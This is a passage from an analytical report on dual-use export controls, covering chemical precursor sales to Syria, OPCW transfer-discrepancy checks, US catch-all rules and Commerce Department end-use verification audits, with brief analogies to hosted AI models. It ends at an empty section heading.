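Later exports were licensed. Between 2004 and 2010 Britain licensed the export of about four tons of sodium fluoride to Syria, which the buyers said was for cosmetics and healthcare products such as toothpaste. Fluorides are on the Australia Group's list because they can also be used to make sarin. In January 2012, with Syria already in civil war, officials approved further licenses for sodium and potassium fluoride. The declared use was finishing metal for window frames and shower cabinets. The government revoked those licenses that summer, after the European Union tightened its sanctions and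 before anything had shipped. Ministers defended the approvals by saying that officials had found no reason to connect the buyer with weapons.

Germany had licensed similar exports in larger quantities. In September 2013, in answer to a parliamentary question from the opposition Left party, the German government disclosed that it had licensed 137 tons of fluorides and other dual-use chemicals for Syria between 2002 and 2006. It later published higher totals for a longer period. The declared uses included metal finishing, toothpaste and the fluoridation of drinking water. The government said it had examined the applications carefully and had no indication that Syria had misused the chemicals.

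Nobody has publicly shown that these declarations were false, and Syrian factories do make toothpaste and window frames. German and British officials reviewed the declarations before approving the sales, but they seem to have judged mainly whether the stated use was plausible, and a weapons program would also have chosen a plausible use. As the fluorides show, common control lists can't settle such cases, because listing an item requires an officer to consider the sale but doesn't help the officer decide whether to believe the buyer.

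### The Belgian isopropanol

Isopropanol is on neither the treaty's schedules nor the Australia Group's list. After the 2013 attack, the European Union required a license to send it to Syria at concentrations of 95 percent or more. Three Flemish companies nevertheless made 24 deliveries to Syria from May 2014 to December 2016, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*. AAE Chemie sold the chemicals, and the handling agents Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics dealt with the shipping. The court summons listed 96 tons of isopropanol, according to RNZ (2018). Middle East Eye's *Belgian firms face prosecution selling Assad nerve gas precursor* gives 168 tons for Syria and Lebanon together. The trade journal WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) also lists acetone, methanol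 and dichloromethane among the cargoes.

By the government's account, a false declaration played a part in this case. Interior minister Jan Jambon told lawmakers that customs papers had wrongly indicated that the goods needed no license, according to VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?*. A finance ministry spokeswoman told Middle East Eye that the firms had left isopropanol off the shipping documents. The companies replied that they had not known about the license requirement and that customs had known about the exports. AAE Chemie also said it had dealt with private customers in Syria for 20 years.

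The public learned of the case in April 2018 from the Belgian magazine Knack and Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) explains that the two started from Comtrade, the UN's database of trade statistics, then filed freedom of information requests and got confirmation from Belgian customs. Customs had brought the case to court by then. The investigation appears to have started with the Dutch authorities.

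The Comtrade lead raises a problem for the ministry's account. Governments supply Comtrade's figures, so an official statistics office had presumably recorded the alcohol exports to Syria under the right heading while the license desk received no application. Anyone who compared the two sets of records in 2014 could have raised questions after the first few deliveries instead of after all 24.

In February 2019 the Antwerp criminal court convicted the three companies and two managers. According to *Belgium* (2019), a note by the international law firm Duane Morris, Anex Customs had to pay €100,000 of a €500,000 fine, with the rest conditional, and AAE Chemie €50,000 of about €346,000. One manager received a 12-month sentence and the other a suspended sentence of four months.

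The court did not need to determine what the isopropanol was for. French officials said in 2017 that Syria had been trying to acquire it since 2014, so weapons use is possible. But hospitals and paint shops still needed it during the war, and no published evidence connects the Belgian drums to a sarin attack.

### Comparing exporters' and importers' figures

In Belgium, the license desk and the statistics office belonged to the same government. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger version of this check, in which two governments report the same trade separately. Each year, every member declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each country in the previous year. If Belgium declares exporting 50 tons of a chemical to Singapore, Singapore should declare importing 50 tons from Belgium. The OPCW's secretariat compares the two figures.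 If they differ by more than a set amount, it calls this a transfer discrepancy and writes to both governments.

This check could catch a scheme like Alcolac's. A shipment falsely declared as bound for Singapore would appear in the American export total but not in Singapore's import total. To hide the gap, the smuggler would need to falsify Singapore's declarations or keep the chemical out of the American figures.

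Mismatches are the normal result. In the declarations for 2023, the OPCW found 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. Of the 807 above the declaration threshold, 567, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies, which involved 89 countries. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a summary by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives almost the same rate for 2019, 581 of 817, and describes earlier years as consistent with that.

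The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes of discrepancies between exporters' and importers' declarations, and they are mostly clerical. Officials type the wrong number, give liters instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in countries that use a decimal comma and fifteen hundred in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can produce a discrepancy in both years, because the exporter counts it in the first and the importer in the second. In one of the guidance's examples, the exporting country declares 58 tonnes of a mixture while the importing country declares its two ingredients separately, so one legitimate sale produces three discrepancies. Few people take such discrepancies as evidence that smugglers divert most of the trade.

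Some mismatches between countries' declarations come from differences in national law. The treaty sets the yearly threshold for declaring trade at 30 tons for a Schedule 3 chemical and one ton for the part of Schedule 2 that includes thiodiglycol, with lower limits for the most toxic items. Governments may require companies to declare smaller amounts, and many do. The Belgian region of Wallonia requires declarations from 500 kilograms per product and country, according to its economic administration's page *Schedule 3 products*, while Britain sets no minimum, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). A country can also apply the one-ton limit to each company instead of to the national total, and so miss several small exporters whose sales add up to more than a ton. Chemicals that pass through a free port may be missing from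 the importing country's figures because its officials never learned of them.

The last of these causes is hard to distinguish from smuggling, since a smuggler would also choose a free port. Among 567 discrepancies, a false destination would look much like an oversight, and the secretariat has to rely on the two governments to investigate. The reply form has an option for a government that has checked its data, found no error and cannot explain the gap. The OPCW does not say how many discrepancies end this way.

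Other limits would remain even if everyone filled in the forms correctly. Governments declare yearly totals, not individual shipments, so a discrepancy does not identify a company. Thirty tons of a Schedule 3 chemical could go missing between two countries each year without counting as a discrepancy. The declarations also omit chemicals outside the schedules, such as isopropanol, and any chemical that an exporter mislabels if the importer repeats the label. The comparison is also slow, and a supplier like Van Anraat could deliver several more cargoes before it was done. The declarations for 2023 came in during 2024, and only 76 of the 102 countries that submitted them met the deadline.

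The remedy is mostly routine administrative work to set common thresholds, train customs officers better, and get officials in the two countries to answer each other's questions. The OPCW held a workshop on discrepancies in October 2024 and discussed them again at its annual meeting of national authorities that November, according to a separate OPCW (2025) note. If the innocent mismatches fell from 567 to 50, an official could reasonably spend a day on each one.

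A similar comparison would be possible for a hosted AI model sold through resellers, because the provider and the reseller each keep a count of the same traffic. Comparing the counts could reveal customers whom the reseller had left out or put in the wrong country. Even if the counts matched, they would not show what anyone used the model for.

### Prosecution and prevention

In the Alcolac and Belgian cases, prosecutors had to show only that the companies had sent goods to a forbidden destination or without a license, which they could do with shipping records. They did not need to establish what happened to the chemical in Iraq or Syria. In van Anraat's case, prosecutors had to prove what he knew about the chemicals' use, and on the genocide charge they failed. An AI provider that asks customers to state their purpose would gain the same kind of advantage that prosecutors had in the first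 two cases, because ending the account of someone who gave a false answer would be easier than proving what that person had done with the model's output.

This advantage disappears when the declaration is true, or when nobody can show that it is false. The companies that sold fluorides to Syria had licenses, and the authorities had accepted their stated uses. Even if some of the fluoride reached a weapons plant, the exporters could say they had told the government everything they knew.

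Declarations seldom stopped a shipment in these cases. Officers at Kennedy airport held the potassium fluoride because they suspected the buyer, and sanctions ended the British fluoride licenses of 2012 although nobody had challenged the declared use. The record is biased toward failures, though, because governments seldom publish the applications they turn down and nobody can count the buyers who never applied.

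There is some evidence that the controls as a whole made it harder for Iraq to obtain precursors. In 1983 it could order 500 tons of thiodiglycol through a single trading firm in the Netherlands. A few years later it depended on van Anraat's chain of companies and on roundabout shipping, and it was building plants to make its own precursors. It still obtained enough thiodiglycol to keep using mustard agent until the war ended in 1988.

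## Catch-all controls on items that no list names

The Flemish companies that sold isopropanol to Syria needed a license only because the European Union had written a special rule for that chemical and that country. Governments cover products they have not thought to list with catch-all controls, which require a license because of an item's end use or end user. An exporter needs a license if it knows or has reason to know that the buyer wants the item for a prohibited purpose, such as making nerve agent, or if the government has told it so. It can therefore sell a steel tank to a foreign brewery without a license but would need one to sell the same tank to a weapons laboratory.

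When a company exports a listed chemical such as sodium fluoride, a licensing officer at least sees the buyer's explanation. An officer sees the sale of an unlisted tank only if the exporter becomes suspicious or the government already has intelligence about the buyer. The exporter, who wants the sale, usually has to be the first to judge the end use.

### Rabta, the supergun and the first rules

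In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, with the help of Imhausen-Chemie, a company in the southwest German town of Lahr. Imhausen disguised the project as a pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong, for which the state-owned engineering group Salzgitter drew up plans. The New York Times reported Imhausen's role on 1 January 1989. The West German government, which had already received American warnings, at first said it had no evidence against the company. In June 1990, after the plant had begun making mustard agent, a court in Mannheim sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for tax evasion and export offenses.

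Iraq also hid weapons projects behind civilian orders. In April 1990 British customs officers on Teesside seized large steel tubes that Sheffield Forgemasters had made for what Iraq called a petrochemical project. The tubes were barrel sections for a giant gun. About two years earlier, the companies involved had asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether they needed a license. Officials compared a description of the pipes with the list of controlled goods and told the companies they did not.

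Germany raised its penalties for export violations in 1990, and the following year it began requiring a license for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were going to an arms factory in certain countries. In the United States, the first Bush administration announced its Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, and the Commerce Department added it to its regulations in 1991. The European Union included a catch-all in its first common rules on dual-use goods in 1994.

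The EU's current catch-all is Article 4 of its 2021 dual-use regulation. It covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs a license once the authorities have told it that an item may be intended for one of these uses. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. Member states may extend the controls to cases where the exporter only suspects such a use. In 2002 the Australia Group added a similar two-part clause for chemical and biological weapons to its guidelines, so its members must now have a catch-all as well as a common list.

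The American rule requires more of exporters, because an exporter that knows of a prohibited use needs a license even if the government does not know about the sale.

### The American triggers

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to review every prohibited use and user in that part before they ship. The oldest triggers concern weapons of mass destruction. An exporter needs a license for almost any American product, even a box of screws, if it knows that the buyer will use the product in certain nuclear activities, certain missiles or drones, or chemical or biological weapons. A separate rule covers nuclear propulsion at sea.

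The military triggers vary by country. For Russia and Belarus, the license requirement covers every item subject to the regulations if it is going to a military use or user. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items on a special list. Even a private company that repairs army trucks can count as a military end user. BIS's published list of such companies is incomplete, so an exporter can't clear a buyer just because its name isn't there.

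BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence services as a trigger and confirmed that Americans may need a license for their activities even when no American product is involved. The text on eCFR covers performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist a prohibited use, including financing and freight forwarding. An American engineer who advises a foreign missile program from Vienna can break this rule without exporting anything. More recent triggers cover supercomputers, the manufacture of advanced chips and, since November 2026, certain data centers.

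### Knowledge and red flags

In American export law, "knowledge" covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes in explaining the data center rule. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. An exporter that tells its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going is therefore in a worse position than one that asks and receives a convincing lie.

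BIS publishes examples of red flags, which are signs that should make an exporter suspicious. The buyer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, offer cash for something very expensive, or order a product that doesn't fit its business, such as sophisticated computers for a small bakery. An exporter that sees a red flag must look into it before going ahead. Otherwise, the exporter generally has no duty to check what the customer says.

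Suppose a manufacturer in Wisconsin sells stainless-steel mixing tanks that are on no control list. A trading company in Dubai orders a 2,000-liter tank for a shampoo factory. The buyer declines the usual installation and training, gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final address, and asks whether the gaskets will resist hydrogen fluoride, which is used to make sarin and has no obvious use in a shampoo factory.

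Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but the manufacturer still has to ask. The factory may have its own engineers, the building may be unfinished, and a clerk may have copied the question about gaskets from another order. If the buyer identifies the factory, and the factory's engineer confirms the mistake by phone on a number the manufacturer found independently, the manufacturer can keep the answers on file and ship without a license. If the buyer won't say where the tank is going, the manufacturer should drop the sale or present the facts to BIS in a license application.

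If the manufacturer ships without asking and the tank is later found in a weapons plant, prosecutors could use the buyer's emails as evidence of conscious disregard. Their case would depend mostly on the gaskets, because the warehouse address and the refusal of training suggest only that the buyer is hiding something, which could be a plan to avoid import duty. Prosecutors would have to show that the manufacturer was aware of a high probability of chemical weapons use, and the regulations do not say how many red flags amount to that.

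The case of Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, was less doubtful. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know its customer Central South CAD Center was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had blacklisted. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Cadence's lawyers identified the link and worked to end the account, but the company then exported to another associated entity. In July 2025 Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty and accepted combined penalties and forfeitures of about $140 million.

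### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also settle whether an exporter needs a license by telling it directly that it does, either in an "is informed" letter to one company or in a published notice to everyone. The letter names the items and the destinations or buyers that BIS believes pose an unacceptable risk of prohibited use or diversion. BIS does not have to show that any particular buyer intends harm. It may give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within days. Goods already on their way must stop until the exporter obtains a license.

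A letter takes effect much faster than a new list entry, which may need months of drafting and agreement among several governments. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors it had received notice that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, although it had designed the chip to stay within the existing limits. It expected to write off as much as $5.5 billion. A letter of June 2026 concerned two of Anthropic's AI models.

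BIS usually doesn't publish the letters, so other exporters may not know what it has decided. A competitor with a similar product may keep selling until it receives its own letter. Companies cannot treat not having a letter as clearance, since the ordinary duty to act on what they know still applies.

### The Entity List and its affiliates

BIS also names users publicly on its Entity List, which dates from 1997. Exporters need a license to supply the foreign companies, institutes and individuals on it, in many cases for every American product. An exporter can comply by searching the list for the buyer's name, without having to work out what the buyer will do with the product. BIS added 142 entities in 2025 by its own count, but Miller & Chevalier found no additions in the first half of 2026.

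The Bureau of Industry and Security can still license exports to listed companies. It says it granted more than 2,100 licenses for such companies under the Biden administration, most of them for the chipmaker SMIC and for Huawei, and only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. These figures compare several years with nine months, and they come from an annual report that praises the current administration throughout.

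The list's weakness is that a listed company can buy through a company the list doesn't name. Until 2025 BIS treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as unlisted unless BIS had listed it too. The affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), listed parties' stakes count together, so a foreign company is covered if two listed companies each own 30 percent of it.

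The rule would close a gap, but it would also require a small exporter to trace the shareholders of a company in Shenzhen. It was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the rule remains suspended and will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

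### Chips used to train AI models

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) explains how the catch-alls could apply to AI. An exporter may need a license to send advanced chips to a data center operator in any country if the exporter knows the operator will train AI models for a company based in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. An operator that already has the chips may also need a license to use them for such training, as may an American who helps with it.

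The policy statement applies only if an exporter knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which is hard to know before the model is trained. BIS partly supplied that knowledge by declaring that access to these chips could enable such uses in the countries concerned. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, a legal analysis, argues that the guidance therefore gives exporters "knowledge" and can create license requirements, even though it is not a regulation. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

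In November 2026 BIS replaced much of this uncertainty with a numerical threshold. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, requires a license if an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data center providing a significant volume of computing power to companies based in those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

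Exporters no longer have to guess whether a future model will help a spy agency. But they still have to check use in one case, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. A data center operator that relies on the exemption will have to know whether its Chinese customer is running a recommender or training a chatbot.

The new rule also reopened a dispute over what the earlier rules covered. BIS says that its 2023 restrictions already applied to chips used in other countries to provide computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that those restrictions did not expressly cover this use, and many companies had assumed that renting out the chips was legal. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

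### Arguments over the duty to know

The main argument for catch-all controls is that weapons programs can change their orders faster than governments can change their lists. If officials list a type of pump, a buyer can order one just below the listed limit or buy the parts separately. Russian missiles and drones have contained ordinary commercial microchips, and the United States and its allies responded with a list of about 50 customs codes for goods that Russia's arms industry needs most. Officials could write that list only after investigators had taken the weapons apart. Until then, only a catch-all or a ban on trade with the user could have covered those parts.

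This argument shows why governments need a backstop, but it does not resolve the complaint that exporters can't tell what the duty requires. The Wisconsin manufacturer in the example would not know how many questions it had to ask. A large company can pay lawyers to decide, but even that may not be enough. Bosch, the German engineering group, accepted a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 over products for Huawei that needed American licenses. BIS said that Bosch's small US export control team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a rule introduced in 2020.

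Enforcement is uneven. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative cases with civil penalties of about $108 million, of which Cadence accounted for $95 million. Civil penalties in calendar 2024 totaled $10 million. BIS also sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. These figures cover every kind of export offense, including guns smuggled to Mexico, so they do not show how often BIS enforces the catch-alls. The Cadence and Bosch cases involved users on the Entity List, as did the $252 million settlement in February 2026 with Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment. It is probably easier to prove that a company supplied a blacklisted customer than that it knew about a weapons project.

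Critics also say that a knowledge standard discourages exporters from asking questions. An exporter that asks may get an answer that requires it to apply for a license or lose the sale, while a competitor that sees no red flags can ship at once. The ban on self-blinding covers only deliberate avoidance, which prosecutors may struggle to distinguish from ordinary lack of curiosity.

BIS has tried to reverse this incentive in its data center rule. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter that claims not to know who uses a data center should have records of the center's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before shipping. An exporter that never asked will therefore find it hard to claim that it didn't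 know who the users were.

The provider of a hosted AI model would face a similar incentive under a knowledge standard. Its logs could contain the equivalent of the question about gaskets, and a provider that kept no logs, or never read them, would face less liability unless the rule also required it to keep and read them.

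## How the US Commerce Department checks dual-use exports

An exporter that asks a customer about a red flag usually has only the customer's answers to rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send someone to inspect the customer's premises. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, according to the BIS annual report.

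BIS publishes such totals but not the results of individual checks, so most of what outsiders know about the program comes from government auditors. These auditors spend more time reading files than visiting factories, and their reports contain more about BIS's office work than about what officers saw abroad.

### The five steps of a check

The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, divides an end-use check into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Export compliance specialists choose the cases and keep the files, and export control officers abroad make most of the visits. The hypothetical sale of a milling machine by an Ohio company to a pump maker in Penang shows how the steps fit together.

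In the targeting step, a specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for exports that look risky. BIS issues a targeting strategy each year that prioritizes sensitive dual-use goods, new technologies and regions of concern. Specialists may pick exports that needed no license as well as licensed ones. A specialist might notice that the Penang firm has never imported a machine tool before and propose a check to a supervisor.

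The specialist tells the Malaysian government, the firm or both that a check is coming, and the officer arranges the visit through the American embassy. The specialist also tries to get the license, the invoice, the bill of lading and a picture of the machine from the exporter, so that the officer knows what to look for. BIS does not require these documents.

The officer then visits the factory, collects evidence such as photographs, and writes a trip report that recommends one of three ratings. A favorable rating means the end user is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations. An unfavorable rating means there are signs of noncompliance, such as a forbidden use or a machine that has gone to somebody else. The rating is unverified if the officer can't complete the check, for example because the officer can't find the firm, the firm refuses to cooperate, or nobody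 can say what happened to the machine.

An unverified rating can therefore apply to a company that moved offices or to a front company that never had one. A favorable rating can also mean less than it seems to, because BIS may check any party to the sale. *Export Controls* (2025), a report on firearms by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a visit to a freight forwarder, which might confirm that the forwarder hands goods on properly but not where they end up. If BIS checked only the forwarder at the Malaysian port, it would learn very little about the factory.

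Within five days of the visit, the specialist enters the result, the recommended rating and any follow-up into BIS's case system. A supervisor reviews the entry, decides the final rating and closes the check.

A favorable result needs no further action. After an unfavorable one, the specialist must put the parties on an internal Watch List, which triggers extra screening if they appear on a later license application. The specialist must also open an investigative lead, which BIS's special agents can develop into a criminal or administrative case. After an unverified result, the parties also go on the Watch List, and the specialist may nominate them for the public Unverified List. Exporters cannot use license exceptions for a company on that list, and they must get a signed statement from it before any export that needs no license.

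### The officers and their workload

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 officers overseas when it asked Congress for more money in 2025. They worked in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa, according to the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. If 12 officers served throughout fiscal 2025, they averaged about 135 visits each, or more than two a week. The officers also explain American rules to foreign companies and work with local governments.

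In countries that no officer covers, BIS sends special agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks under its Sentinel Program. The agents are trained investigators but seldom know the local market. They usually travel between May and September, once BIS has its annual budget. Because they plan their trips weeks ahead, they can rarely make a pre-license check, which BIS wants done within 14 days of the request. BIS often asks American diplomats or trade officers who already live in the country to make those checks instead.

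BIS appears to miss its deadlines by a wide margin. In the records GAO examined, pre-license checks took an average of 159 days from opening to closing, and post-shipment checks, which have a 60-day target, took 91. But the case system does not record the date of the visit, so BIS can't readily tell whether the officer visited late or visited promptly and the file then waited months for a supervisor's approval.

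GAO also found that BIS gives new officers no training designed for the job. BIS's handbook and written procedures dated from 2016, and the officers GAO interviewed either did not know of the procedures or did not find them useful. Most officers had worked for BIS as special agents and had learned to do checks during Sentinel trips, so the lack of training matters most for the occasional recruit from another agency.

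The number of checks has grown roughly in line with enforcement staffing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a separate report on the BIS workforce, lists 1,033 checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in fiscal 2023, a rise of 46 percent. Enforcement positions rose 44 percent, from 171 to 247, between fiscal 2013 and 2024. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked for the analysis behind the staff numbers in BIS's yearly requests, BIS provided none.

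For fiscal 2026 BIS asked for 18 more officers abroad and 193 more special agents at home. Special agents investigate leads from the checks, and BIS says its agents average 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. Congress has since provided money to hire more export control officers, according to the Inspector General.

### Checks on firearms

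The staffing gaps are clearest in the gun trade. In March 2020 the State Department transferred control of most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms to Commerce. From fiscal 2021 to 2023 Commerce made 310 checks on firearms and related items in 58 countries, equal to 1.6 percent of the license applications it had decided. GAO reports that 92 percent of the checks had favorable results.

Few export control officers were near the places where diversion was most likely. In 2024 the State and Commerce Departments identified 36 countries where guns sold to private buyers were at high risk of diversion or misuse. That October, 26 of the 36 were outside any officer's area, and most of those 26 were in Africa or the Western Hemisphere. In 2023 a gunman assassinated an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that Commerce had licensed for export to Peru. BIS officials had told GAO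 in 2018 that they knew about the trafficking risk in Latin America, but Commerce did not request money for officers in Central and South America until its fiscal 2025 budget.

Export control officers made only about 55 percent of the firearms checks. Sentinel agents made 38 percent, and diplomats and trade officers made the rest. The trade officers, whose main job is to promote American exports, made 14 of the checks, in ten countries. In 11 of these, the officer who made or assisted with the check also had the job of recruiting local companies to attend the SHOT Show, a large American gun trade fair. In two cases the officer signed up the company as a delegate while completing the check on it.

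GAO criticized the officers' incentives but did not show that any of these ratings was wrong. A favorable rating is still weaker evidence when it comes from someone whose performance is judged partly on exports. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write rules for such conflicts of interest.

In May 2024, BIS adopted a policy of normally refusing licenses for gun sales to private buyers in the 36 countries, and it repealed the policy in September 2025. If it now approves more of these sales, it will depend more on visits to the buyers.

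### Machine tools for a missile factory

The best-known diversion of licensed dual-use goods in US trade with China during this period was discovered without a visit by a Commerce officer. In 1993 a Chinese state company, the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), agreed to buy surplus equipment, including machine tools, from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. According to the House Select Committee's *Manufacturing Processes*, a chapter of a congressional report on China's acquisition of American technology, 19 of the machine tools needed individual licenses. Some had made parts for the B-1 bomber at a plant in Columbus, Ohio.

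Commerce approved the export in 1994 after a long review. The licenses allowed CATIC to use the machine tools only at a specified place and only to make commercial aircraft. McDonnell Douglas shipped them between September 1994 and March 1995, according to *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*, a report by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms proliferation. *Time* later reported that within months McDonnell Douglas discovered that some of the tools had gone to a factory in Nanchang that also made Silkworm missiles.

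Commerce then took six months to open a formal investigation, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1996). The House Select Committee looked into an allegation that the department had discouraged its Los Angeles field office from investigating. Commerce concluded in late 1995 that three Chinese companies had knowingly broken the rules.

Federal prosecutors later brought a 16-count indictment against McDonnell Douglas and CATIC. Six of the 13 machines were diverted, according to FreightWaves' *DOJ Indicts McDonnell Douglas, CATIC for Illegal Exports to China*, a trade press report. The criminal case ended in 2001 with a no-contest plea by one of CATIC's American affiliates, and McDonnell Douglas settled with Commerce.

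An officer who visited the place named in the licenses could have seen that some machines were missing, without working out what they were making, because the machines were too large to hide easily. This kind of check works best when the license ties a large object to an address. The harder problem was the response, since the department waited half a year after it received the report.

BIS probably could not have made such a visit quickly. In 1995 GAO judged Commerce's checks in China inadequate, partly because the Chinese government was reluctant to cooperate.

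### GAO's review of 2004

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined post-shipment verification in all countries. According to the report, Commerce approved 26,340 licenses for dual-use exports in fiscal 2000 to 2002, 28 percent of them for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. Commerce completed 428 post-shipment checks in those years. The Arms Control Association's *Dual-Use Exports Largely Go Unchecked* compares this with nearly 7,700 approvals for countries of concern, a coverage rate of about 6 percent. FreightWaves reported that 325 of the checks, or 76 percent, were favorable.

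The auditors were more concerned about how much a favorable check showed. Commerce attached conditions to 99 percent of its licenses, according to FreightWaves. A condition might forbid the buyer from using a machine to make military parts. But the officials who made the visits often did not check whether buyers were meeting these conditions, and they lacked the technical training to judge compliance.

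GAO also found that the results had little effect on later licensing decisions, so an unfavorable check might not stop the next sale to the same buyer. Commerce generally agreed with GAO's recommendations.

### The audit of May 2026

The Inspector General's most recent audit covers checks that BIS classed as relating mainly to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The United States imposed strict controls on both countries after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Because BIS refuses licenses for sensitive exports to either country, its specialists looked for goods that might reach them through other countries. They recorded 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, out of 2,988 worldwide.

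| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

About 80 percent of the checks were favorable. Unfavorable results rose from two to 36 while the number of checks nearly tripled. The specialists may have become better at picking cases, or there may have been more diversion. Because the specialists pick cases that look risky, these shares do not show how often exports in general are diverted.

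The auditors interviewed all eight specialists who chose the checks. Most did not say whether they used BIS's own targeting strategy, and one did not know it. One specialist searched the previous 12 months of exports, while another went back as far as five years. None did a risk assessment for their region. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using filters and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

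They also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. This may be the most serious finding on targeting, because it prevents BIS from learning from its own results. If 36 checks in a year turn out badly, BIS should be able to look up which warning signs led to them and search for the same signs elsewhere. The case system could not combine data from different sources, and BIS had no real way to measure how much the checks improved compliance.

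The auditors then examined 157 of the 676 files and found that shipping papers or other supporting records were missing from the system in 111 of them, or 71 percent. When the auditors asked, the specialists produced further documents for 79 of the 111. The specialists could find no records for seven checks, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors based final ratings on the trip reports, sometimes without seeing photographs or emails the officers had collected.

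The 71 percent is not an estimate for all 676 checks. The auditors reviewed every unfavorable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, chosen by judgment. Records for the other 519 may be better or worse. But missing papers matter more in the files the auditors reviewed, because BIS might need them to prove a violation.

Follow-up was also inconsistent. Specialists had opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks, which BIS officials attributed to other actions taken instead or to lack of oversight. After the 94 unverified checks, specialists added the parties to the Watch List promptly in only 26 cases. In 15 cases they never did, and in one they took 706 days. BIS told the auditors that adding a party should take days and blamed the delays on the workload at the height of the new sanctions. Specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors had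 asked about them.

The public Unverified List was even less complete. It gained parties from only eight of the 94 checks, and specialists conceded that they should have made nominations after 19 of the checks. One company that was supposedly receiving goods in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, so an exporter searching the list would not have found it. Supervisors attributed the lapse to staff turnover.

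An AI provider would find it easier to pick out suspicious accounts for review, since it can scan its own traffic automatically. It would still need someone to act on the results and record why each account was flagged, or it could repeat these failures even with better data.

The Inspector General had already made some of the same criticisms in 2020, reporting that specialists chose checks inconsistently and that some checks had stayed open for years because no supervisor had given a final rating. BIS promised written procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data.

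The auditors had also planned to assess how BIS prosecutes violations, but they dropped that part because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it had opened. Such cases usually take four or five years, so the low number is not in itself a sign of failure.

### BIS's reply

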